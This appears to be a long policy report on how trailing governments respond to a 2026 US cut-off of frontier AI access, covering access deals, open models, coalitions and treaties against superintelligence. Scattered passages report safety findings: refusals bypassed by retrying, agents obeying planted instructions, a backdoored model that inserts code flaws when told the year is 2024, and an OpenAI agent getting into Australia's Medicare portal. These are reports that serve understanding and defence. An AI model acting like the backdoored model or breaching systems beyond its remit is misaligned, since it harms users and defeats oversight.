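At the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, Macron told reporters it was good that American officials recognised that advanced AI could be dangerous, but he urged them not to keep the technology to themselves. His main argument was commercial, that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

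The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models for cyber defence. Macron expected progress within weeks. The US government lifted the controls 13 days after the summit, but it attributed this to Anthropic's work on safeguards, and the first trusted partners to regain access were American organisations.

Macron also promised to increase funding for France's own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down. This is the clearest example of an official linking new spending to the cut-off, and the race model would predict it after a rise in W. But Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) gives no amount, and a promise without a figure is weak evidence of a change in policy.

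Other European plans came too early to be a response. The European Commission announced its package to support European technology before the order. SoftBank's plan to spend up to €75 billion on French data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*) also seems to have been under way already. British, Canadian and South Korean ministers gave broader reasons for their autumn budgets, so it is hard to say how much the cut-off influenced them.

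### Would access deals hold?

Forethought's plan for securing access includes hosting data centres, buying shares in developers and using positions in the chip supply chain. A useful test of each measure is whether it would have helped in June, when the US government thought foreign access was dangerous and had a legal means of stopping it.

Hosting would probably have failed that test. Lutnick's order applied to foreigners in every country, so French users would have lost Fable 5 even if it had been running in France. A contract guaranteeing access wouldn't have helped, because the developer would have risked criminal penalties for honouring it.

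The host could threaten to turn off the data centre. Turning it off would hurt the developer if it couldn't quickly find other chips, but the host would also lose income and jobs. Forethought thinks hosting would strengthen the developer's position in disputes with its own government, which seems plausible if enough of the developer's computing power is abroad. A host could also ask the US government to endorse the access guarantee before construction starts. A later administration might still go back on that endorsement, but it would be breaking a promise to an ally rather than overruling a company.

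Shares are an even weaker guarantee of access. At Anthropic's June valuation, a 5% stake would cost about $48 billion, nearly a tenth of the cost of Leicht's frontier project. A large shareholder may get a seat on the board, but a board can't tell a company to ignore export controls. State investment funds from Singapore and Qatar had bought shares in Anthropic in 2025, and the order made no exception for either country. The funds had invested to make money, so this isn't a perfect test of shares bought in exchange for access.

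Shares would also be poor insurance against a cut-off, since a long ban on foreign sales would reduce the company's income and probably its share price. They would work better as insurance against American developers becoming very profitable while their customers abroad fall behind.

Supply-chain positions are more promising because they affect something the US government itself needs. Winter-Levy and colleagues think they would help middle powers in almost every future they consider, and most of all in one where progress is fast and nobody can easily copy the best models. But the countries with the strongest positions would find them hard to use:

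- The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Withholding new machines would slow the construction of chip factories, but existing ones could keep working for some time. ASML also uses American components, so the United States could retaliate directly.
- Taiwan could do more immediate damage, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. But it relies on American support against China, so it can hardly afford such a dispute.
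- South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI processors need. A halt in deliveries would soon disrupt Nvidia's production, but it would also cut the tax revenue that is helping to pay for South Korea's own AI programme.

The June cut-off lasted less than three weeks, so a ban on new chip-making machines would have had almost no effect before the cut-off ended. Supply-chain leverage is therefore more useful for deterring a cut-off than for reversing one, but it only deters if the threat is believable. Leicht warns that the United States could respond with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence, which would especially hurt European countries supporting Ukraine.

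Forethought's version ultimately depends on a threat to supply China instead, which it admits is far outside what is politically acceptable today. The threat might also backfire, because officials who restrict a model for fear that it will reach China are unlikely to give it to a country that threatens to send China chips. Forethought adds that a superintelligent AI might make the United States strong enough to abandon a deal, and suggests that allies should then be able to destroy American data centres, though it is hard to imagine any US government agreeing to that.

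None of the three strategies would stop a government from cutting off access if it were convinced it faced a serious security threat, though a strong supply-chain position might make it hesitate. An ally may do better by addressing the security concern directly. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June covered foreign employees of approved organisations, so nationality alone no longer barred access once the department trusted the employer and the safeguards. A government could ask the United States to approve its cyber agency and main infrastructure companies in advance, in return for strict rules on who uses the models and where. Its most important defenders might then keep access during another cut-off, but ordinary businesses would still lose it.

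## How does access to open models change the choice?

A government that has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. A French hospital running one on its own computers in June 2026 would have been unaffected by the American cut-off. Good open models make a national model less valuable because they offer part of the same protection for free. Open models also give criminals powerful tools, so a government that saves money on catching up may need to spend some of it on resilience.

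### What a government gains

A developer can't change or retire a model that runs on somebody else's machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists this among the benefits of open models, along with keeping data private, adapting the model to particular tasks and paying only for computing power. A tax office that has spent a year testing its software with one model may value this stability as much as the price.

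Engineers usually adapt a model by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a country's court judgments. This takes far fewer chips than the original training.

Researchers can also inspect an open model by recording its internal activity, altering parts of it and seeing how its answers change, although they can't read its weights as they would read a computer program. Some of the research by AISI's Model Transparency team depends on having the weights. Open models make such research much cheaper, because a university in a trailing country can study a fairly capable model without paying to train one or asking a company for access.

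Open models are often cheaper to run too. AISI found that a 100-million-token attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so a ministry running a model on its own chips might pay more if those chips sit idle half the time.

### What it still lacks

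Governments need chips to run open models. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs about a terabyte of memory. Just holding it would take at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, and serving a whole civil service would take many more. Governments that can wait for smaller models to catch up need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier's performance within a year.

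Those chips will often be American designs, whichever country the model comes from. Brookings recommends keeping open models as a fallback in case a government loses access to closed ones. But it also cites Noetra, a Japanese venture developing models for robots and factories, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The United States could block Noetra's next purchase of processors even if every model Noetra used were open.

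Developers of open models usually publish the weights and a technical paper but withhold the training data and much of the code. A government that dislikes something a model has learned can train it further, but it can't remove the offending data and repeat the original training. The government also doesn't get the team that could build the next version, and developers don't have to release one.

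### Adapting a model or training one

Singapore has tried both approaches with SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first versions from scratch in 2023. It then began adapting foreign open models, starting with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen.

For that version, AI Singapore continued training a 32-billion-parameter model on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or about 2 × 10²² in total here. Under the chip assumptions used for the EU's threshold, the computing would cost about $27,000. Staff, data and failed attempts surely cost much more, and the government had set aside S$70 million for the wider programme.

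Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus from scratch with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the same method gives an estimated computing cost of about $9 million. The developers published the training data and code as well as the weights.

| | SEA-LION, Qwen version | Apertus, larger version |
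|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Alibaba's Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | None |
| Estimated computing cost | $27,000 | $9 million |
| Training the country can repeat | The last stage | All of it |
| Developers' own results at release | Best open model under 200 billion parameters on Southeast Asian language tests | About level with Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, from 2024 |

Source: AI Singapore and the Apertus developers; costs calculated as above, for the final training only.

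The 300-fold difference in cost is misleading because it leaves out the expensive original training, which Alibaba had already paid for. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the one that AI Singapore used would have taken slightly more computing to train than Apertus.

A government that mainly wants a good assistant in Thai or Tamil should probably do what Singapore did. The Swiss project produced a model whose training data a court can examine and a team that has trained a large model from start to finish. That team would be much more valuable if foreign developers stopped releasing weights. But neither project brought its country much closer to the frontier.

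### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months, or 7 points.

For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, so a delay calculated from one model is much less reliable than the average.

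AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The estimate is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking an encryption scheme. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

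GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both did worse on AISI's simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leader in cyber capability even when new. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

| Published | Ability tested | Open models | Delay | Source |
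|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Summer 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Not specified | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

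Governments can't use the general estimate in place of the cyber one, because a model can be good at mathematics and translation but poor at sustaining a 32-step attack, and an average over many tests would hide that. A ministry choosing an office assistant should look at the general estimate, and a cyber agency preparing for better-equipped criminals should look at the cyber one. AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. The two estimates also moved in opposite directions, although a change of one month in Epoch AI's average may mean nothing.

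Neither figure shows when open models will match today's best closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis scores to calculate that GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points. If open models take a year to gain those nine points, the delay will be a year, regardless of the June calculation.

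How quickly open models catch up matters most for cyber capabilities, because closed models improved sharply in April 2026. A lag of four to seven months behind Mythos Preview would put an open equivalent between August and November. AISI says its result can't predict whether that will happen, because GLM-5.2 had only matched closed models from before the April jump.

Later tests suggest the jump was hard to copy. The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2%. CAISI had earlier concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

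### The Carnegie framework

How far open models trail the frontier is also central to the framework that Winter-Levy and colleagues published at the Carnegie Endowment in October 2026. They classify possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and by the size of the frontier premium. A government that knew both would have a fairly good idea of where to invest.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Catching up | Adoption | Risk mitigation |
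|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Out of reach for one country | Depends on American permission | Prepare for systems that few people can test |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Quickly out of date | Urgent | Urgent, because criminals get the same tools |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Possible for a rich coalition | Depends on a country's tier | Helps a country qualify for better access |
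| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Mostly unnecessary | The main source of benefit | Time to learn from experience |

Source: Winter-Levy and colleagues for the scenarios; the last three columns are inferences from the two variables.

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to restrict the best models. Whether a country could adopt the best systems would depend on its leverage over the supply chain. A large gap between the best models and open ones would help defenders in one way, because criminals would wait longer for an open equivalent. Countries would still be exposed to mistakes by the systems' owners, as Australia was when an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare portal.

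If progress is fast and the premium small, everyone soon has nearly the best AI, and a national model could be outdated within months of its launch. In Transform or Die, the countries whose factories and hospitals adapted fastest would win. The case for resilience spending is also strongest in this scenario, because defenders would face new capabilities every few months and couldn't rely on developers to keep those capabilities from criminals.

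Slow progress would give a trailing government more time. In Tiered Access, the best models remain well ahead, but they would advance less during the four years a coalition might take to build one. A single country would probably do better to bargain for access. A competent security institute and strict controls on users might help it become one of the most trusted customers, so risk mitigation could improve access as well as safety.

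Adopt for Advantage most closely resembles the history of ordinary business software. A government could take a good open model, pay for training and better data, and expect most of the benefit to come from using it well. A national model would still make sense for a neglected language or for secret work. Regulators could wait to see which uses caused harm before writing detailed rules.

Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the two variables aren't independent and that the world may move from one scenario to another. A country can also be in two scenarios at once. With a four-month delay, the premium is small for translating letters but large for a bank defending itself against attackers who have the best closed model. A government could reasonably use open models for most office work and still bargain hard to get its cyber agency access to one or two closed models.

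The framework does not account for what makes AI valuable. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that if the main benefit is military, great powers can restrict access to their systems. If it is economic, a lead has strategic value only once the technology spreads through the economy and, ideally, to allies. So a large premium on scientific research might be less dangerous for a middle power than the same premium on cyberattacks, because the leader would have more reason to share.

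Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments that can't tell which future is coming to gather information and keep their options open. They also warn that waiting for certainty can leave governments worse off, and cite Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors and China's in electric vehicles as bets that succeeded. But these well-known examples were chosen with hindsight, and other governments lost money on similar bets.

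### Capabilities that nobody can recall

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, filter dangerous requests, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights. They can train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training.

DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly when AISI asked it to work out how a finished program functioned, but AISI got past these refusals by trying again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

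An October report by Epoch AI researchers describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 per attack. Each attack required a single click by the victim. Firefox's developers publish fixes before users receive them, which gives attackers a chance to work out what was wrong. The developers can shorten this delay, and a government can make sure its own computers install each update on the day it arrives.

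AISI describes the delay before open models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. But a government without access to the best closed models may not get a comparable tool until an open one is released, and criminals can get it the same day.

Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French safety organisation, calls that overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

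Papadatos is probably right about most public bodies. Hugging Face employs many engineers who can run AI models, while a rural hospital may have one person managing its entire network. How much a free model helps defend these bodies therefore depends on public spending on staff to use it. US rules are unlikely to make up for a shortage of staff, since the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models so far, and the leading open models are Chinese.

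### Depending on Chinese developers

A government that uses DeepSeek through the company's website sends its data to China and can lose the service at any time. Running a copy in a government data centre with no outside connection avoids both problems. The remaining worry is what the developer trained the model to do.

In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in discouraging the use of Chinese AI, but other institutes can repeat such tests because the weights are public.

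A deliberately hidden weakness would be harder to find. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. A tester who never entered 2024 would have seen nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has done anything similar, and an American one could do it too.

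The risk of using an open model depends on the task. A model that drafts museum leaflets can do little damage, and staff can check its work. Brookings expects regulators, security services and insurers to reject Chinese control systems in critical infrastructure, whatever the price. It still thinks middle powers should be free to adapt Chinese open models wherever they can do so securely.

Political pressure may narrow that choice. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined an American-led supply-chain group and, three weeks later, a Chinese-led AI organisation. It has also signed a data centre deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion. Like many trailing countries, it could end up running Chinese models on American chips. The State Department says countries can't be trusted partners while "substantively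 engaging" in competing initiatives. Downloading a free Chinese model may not count as substantive engagement, but a government can't be sure Washington will always agree.

### If the supply of weights dries up

Developers release open models out of self-interest. Open models attract users, and foreign customers who distrust a Chinese website may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own computers. But a company with an excellent model may prefer to sell access to it. Alibaba and Meta are both known for open models, yet Epoch AI's records list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the developers' own services. Neither company has stopped releasing weights altogether.

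If every developer stopped releasing open models, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind the frontier. The score of OpenAI's best general model on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points between August 2025 (GPT-5) and April 2026 (GPT-5.5). At that pace, an 8-point gap between open models and the frontier would double in about eight and a half months. SEA-LION would have only old models to build on, although AI Singapore's experience with several developers' models would protect it if only one of them stopped. The Swiss team could train another model, but probably not one as good as the discontinued foreign ones.

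American companies could also slow the development of open models by blocking distillation, which requires many answers from the stronger model. According to Business Standard, US officials and AI companies accuse China of distilling American models on a large scale, which Beijing denies.

A company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning, limiting bulk use or closing suspicious accounts. None of these fully works, because a competitor can ask questions that look like a student's and spread them over thousands of accounts. Keeping the model from the public works better, but the company loses its customers.

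The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on cyberattacks. A plausible reason is that American models refuse to help the public with the most dangerous tasks, so a competitor has few good answers to copy. This would help explain why the gap is larger in cyber than in general ability, though a shortage of chips could have the same effect. If refusals are part of the cause, safeguards on closed models also delay the spread of dangerous skills through open ones.

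Effective blocking would give defenders more time before criminals got the same tools. It would also make a national model more attractive, because the free alternatives would be worse. But a trailing government's own developers would lose the same shortcut, so the model would cost more to build.

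## What changes when trailing governments act together?

Trailing governments acting together can afford things that none could buy alone, and foreign developers find them harder to ignore. In the autumn of 2026, more than twenty of these governments signed joint statements on AI, but little new money has followed, and few changes in developers' behaviour can be traced to joint action.

### What pooling can buy

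A model costs the same to train whether one country uses it or thirty do. Leicht's frontier project, at about $125 billion a year, would take nearly 7% of South Korea's annual output but only about 0.5% of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia. Pooling would make the project possible, but it would still be expensive. If members paid in proportion to the size of their economies, Canada would pay roughly $11 billion a year, about 40 times the average yearly budget of its 2024 computing strategy.

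Supporters of a joint model think the chance to build one won't last. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and six European institutions (Paris Peace Forum, 2025), argues that "bridge powers" could still afford frontier training if they coordinated, but that latecomers risk lasting weakness. It cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that clever design can get close to the frontier at much lower cost. That evidence looks weaker a year later, because Mistral's best model trails several Chinese open models and DeepSeek's low published cost covered only its final training run. Forethought advises middle powers against frontier development altogether.

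Regulators also gain from acting together. In the earlier example, a developer wouldn't spend €50 million complying with the rules of a country worth only €20 million a year to it. Ten such countries with one set of rules would be worth €200 million a year, so the developer would comply. But if they kept ten separate sets of rules, each costing €50 million, it would leave all ten.

Testing is easier to share than models or laws. In November 2024 nine countries, including the United States, and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In an exercise published in 2025, Singapore's institute led other members in testing two open models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. They found that the models' safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. British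 testers could hardly have covered all those languages alone. But the network can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model, so members still depend on their own agreements or laws for access.

Governments can also bargain together. At the June 2026 summit in Évian, G7 leaders asked AI executives for a "trusted partnership" on sharing frontier models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman, who attended, called for an "international forum" where countries could agree on guardrails, SecurityWeek reports. The United States is a G7 member, so the other members were asking their strongest ally for a favour more than bargaining as a bloc of customers.

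### What gets in the way

Members of a coalition would probably argue most over who controls the finished model. If they kept the only copy in France, Canada would depend on France instead of the United States. Giving every member a copy of the weights would solve that problem, but each copy would be another target for thieves, and any member could sell or publish its own. Members would also have to agree on what the model should refuse to do and whether their armed forces could use it.

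Governments find it hard to agree on how to fund a joint AI model, even when they all want it. Each wants the data centre and jobs at home, and may hope the others will build the model without its money. If the coalition spreads the work among its members to keep them happy, the project will cost more.

Members also have different ties to the two AI powers. Chatham House describes an alternative in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. A good enough offer could persuade a member to leave a coalition. But the American order of June 2026 made no exception for allies, so a guarantee might be worth less than it appears.

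Joint decisions are slow too. NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris* reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for AI in February 2025. Bidding for the plan's gigafactories closed 21 months later. In the first 14 of those months, AI models went from failing all of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks to passing most of them.

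### A club for AI middle powers

Shortly before India's AI summit in February 2026, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) proposed that the EU start a club of AI middle powers and invite others such as Canada and Japan. Members would fund joint research into cheaper ways of building AI, share computing power, and offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese products. ECFR would leave joint regulation for later because it thinks most of these governments aren't interested yet.

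The computing exchange is the most practical part. Other members would pay for time on the EU's gigafactories and open their own public computers to Europeans. A team in Toronto could then use idle chips in Spain, though the exchange wouldn't create any new ones. Members could start with the public computers they already have.

The joint research is a riskier bet. ECFR hopes that new methods will cut the cost of frontier AI, but accepts that they will still need a lot of computing power. If the club published a breakthrough, American companies could run it on far more chips than the club has. Keeping it secret would protect the club's lead but make it harder for researchers in several countries to work together.

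Events since February have partly contradicted ECFR on regulation. Australia, Canada and the European Commission joined the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI. Britain, India, Japan and South Korea weren't on the first list of supporters, which fits ECFR's view of Japan and India. Still, 20 countries agreed on a safety statement, while no group that large has agreed to build a model.

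Smaller groups of governments have begun to act together. France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in early 2026. In *Frontier AI Initiative*, the European think tank CFG called it the best-funded non-profit AI project in the world and said its success would depend on a clear mission, good security and leaders who understood both technology and politics. In March 2026, the Commission was still looking for experts to join a discussion forum, according to its *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*.

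In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers promised to explore working together on frontier models with safety built into the design. Britain and Norway agreed in November to explore sharing computing infrastructure and jointly developing military AI. The Cabinet Office text of that agreement creates no obligations and makes all of the work subject to available resources.

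### CERN and Airbus

ECFR's joint research would be a step towards what many supporters call a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European governments founded in 1954. Its members share machines that none of them could sensibly build alone. Each pays roughly in proportion to its national income and has one vote on the council.

CERN avoids the argument about control because its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. Its discoveries, such as the Higgs boson, also can't be sold. Members of a joint project to build a frontier model would have much more to fight over, because the model would be valuable to companies, criminals and armies.

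CERN also had more time than an AI project would have. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and scientists switched it on in 2008. No rival overtook it in those 14 years, partly because the United States had cancelled its own giant collider in 1993. If a coalition took even three years to approve and build an AI cluster, its competitors would be using much better chips by the time it opened. CERN is a better model for joint safety research than for a shared cluster, because members would mostly want to publish the safety results.

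Airbus is a closer comparison for a commercial model, since European governments created it to compete with American companies that dominated the market. France, West Germany and Britain agreed to build an airliner in 1967. Britain left in 1969 and rejoined ten years later, though a British company made the wings in the meantime. Governments lent money for new aircraft and recovered it from sales. The first Airbus used American-designed engines, much as an allied AI project would run on American chips.

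Airbus took until 2003 to deliver more aircraft than Boeing. It could succeed despite being late because a successful airliner sells for decades, whereas an AI model can be overtaken within months. European governments also owned or heavily influenced many of the companies involved in Airbus, but Mistral and Cohere have private investors, who may not want the companies to merge their work or hand over their model weights.

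After a long trade dispute over Airbus subsidies, the United States retaliated in 2019 with tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods. It might respond much faster to an AI project that it considered a security threat.

### The declarations of September and November 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The official list of signatories, dated the same day, has 22 names representing 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Finland has two names on the list because its president and prime minister both signed.

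News reports differ on how many joined the call. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission, while *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives 22 leaders. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (The Straits Times) lists Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries, which matches the official list.

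The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI reached certain capabilities. Albanese signed two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach.

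The call isn't binding, and Hindustan Times points out that it sets no capability thresholds and creates no agency. Even the "mandatory" testing would be part of protocols that companies write for themselves, unless a government made it law. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent.

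France led the next attempt. On 9 November Emmanuel Macron held an online meeting of political leaders and AI executives, which produced the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups as its first signatories. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere.

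The signatories promised a common framework for testing models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They gave the international network of institutes a role in making results comparable. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) also reports a commitment on information sharing and early warning. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong.

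| | September call | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first official list | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 countries |
| Companies | None | 10 |
| Notable absences | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |

Source: President of the Republic of Finland; Prime Minister of Canada; The Jakarta Post; BetaKit.

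The Paris call has fewer governments on its first list but includes two of the leading developers. Britain and Japan attended the meeting but are not on that list, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped write the blueprint for a joint model, complained that the call lacked enforcement power.

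The text is also weak because the safety standards companies promise to follow are those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most obvious authority is the US government, which hasn't signed and has so far relied on voluntary commitments at home.

By late November, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris call. In a video message to a UN summit in Barbados, he argued that companies should have to accept its principles to enter markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Companies that refused would then face a real penalty, but each government would have to put the requirement into law. At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks.

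### Joint pressure to prevent superintelligence

Neither declaration calls for a halt to building more capable AI. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, proposes a treaty through which middle powers would pressure the United States and China to stop developing superintelligence. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

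They think middle powers otherwise face a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies with one superpower and hopes the winner will respect its independence. Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power would then have no second chance to bargain, and the wager wouldn't protect it if the superpower lost control of its AI.

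The treaty would work in stages:

1. Governments sign, but the treaty takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of world output and 20% of world population. Early members therefore avoid a costly confrontation while the group is weak.
2. Members accept checks on their own AI research. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.
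3. If a country pursues dangerous research outside the checks, all members respond together. They begin with tighter export controls and move through targeted sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Amadori and colleagues hope that growing trade pressure would eventually persuade one superpower to join, which would leave the other isolated.

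The population threshold would be hard to reach without India or several other large developing countries. By a rough calculation from recent national figures, the 20 countries on the September list have about 15% of the world's output and 6% of its population. Counting the whole EU raises these shares to about 25% and 9%. Adding India alone would take the group past both thresholds, but India didn't even sign the non-binding September call.

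It is also doubtful that the coalition would have enough leverage. Roussel and colleagues' model gives a rough estimate of how much it would need. Suppose two superpowers are level, each expects the other to race, and W and C are both 1. Each is then 0.056 better off racing than pausing, so a penalty worth more than 5.6% of a safe win would make it pause. If we assume a safe win is worth $20 trillion, the penalty would have to exceed $1.1 trillion, or about $2.1 trillion for a government that ignored the harm from a catastrophe.

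For comparison, the United States exports about $3 trillion of goods and services a year to the whole world. Targeted sanctions would fall far short of the required penalty. A broad embargo lasting several years might be large enough, but it would also hurt the coalition's members, and their voters would have to tolerate that. Amadori and colleagues accept that even full isolation may fail once a superpower believes total victory is within reach, so they want the coalition to act early.

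*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the opposite assumption, that no agreement can work without the United States and China. Those two countries would lead the agreement, and others with power or specific leverage over AI could join the governing council later. Middle powers would have less say under this plan, but they wouldn't need to force a superpower to do anything.

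The risk of retaliation is a strong argument against the coercive plan. Acting together would spread the harm among members, but the United States could still single out the weakest. Estonia and Latvia rely on American military protection and could hardly risk losing it. The United States could also hurt many other members by cutting off AI services or chips. The self-defence clause is even more dangerous because it would mean threatening a nuclear power over research inside its own borders. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depart from established practice, but think the possibility of human extinction justifies them.

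Even a successful treaty might not last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Controls on large computing clusters would then stop working, and the coalition would have to monitor much smaller computers, including those of its own members. The paper suggests that steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting it.

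Middle powers may have more success helping two superpowers that already want to pause. In the Trust scenario of Roussel and colleagues' model, each superpower prefers a joint pause but fears being the only one to stop. A neutral country could help check that both had stopped. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (Astralis Foundation, 2026) also suggests this role. A pause has some public support. In a poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. But Roussel and colleagues also mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

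### Money and conduct so far

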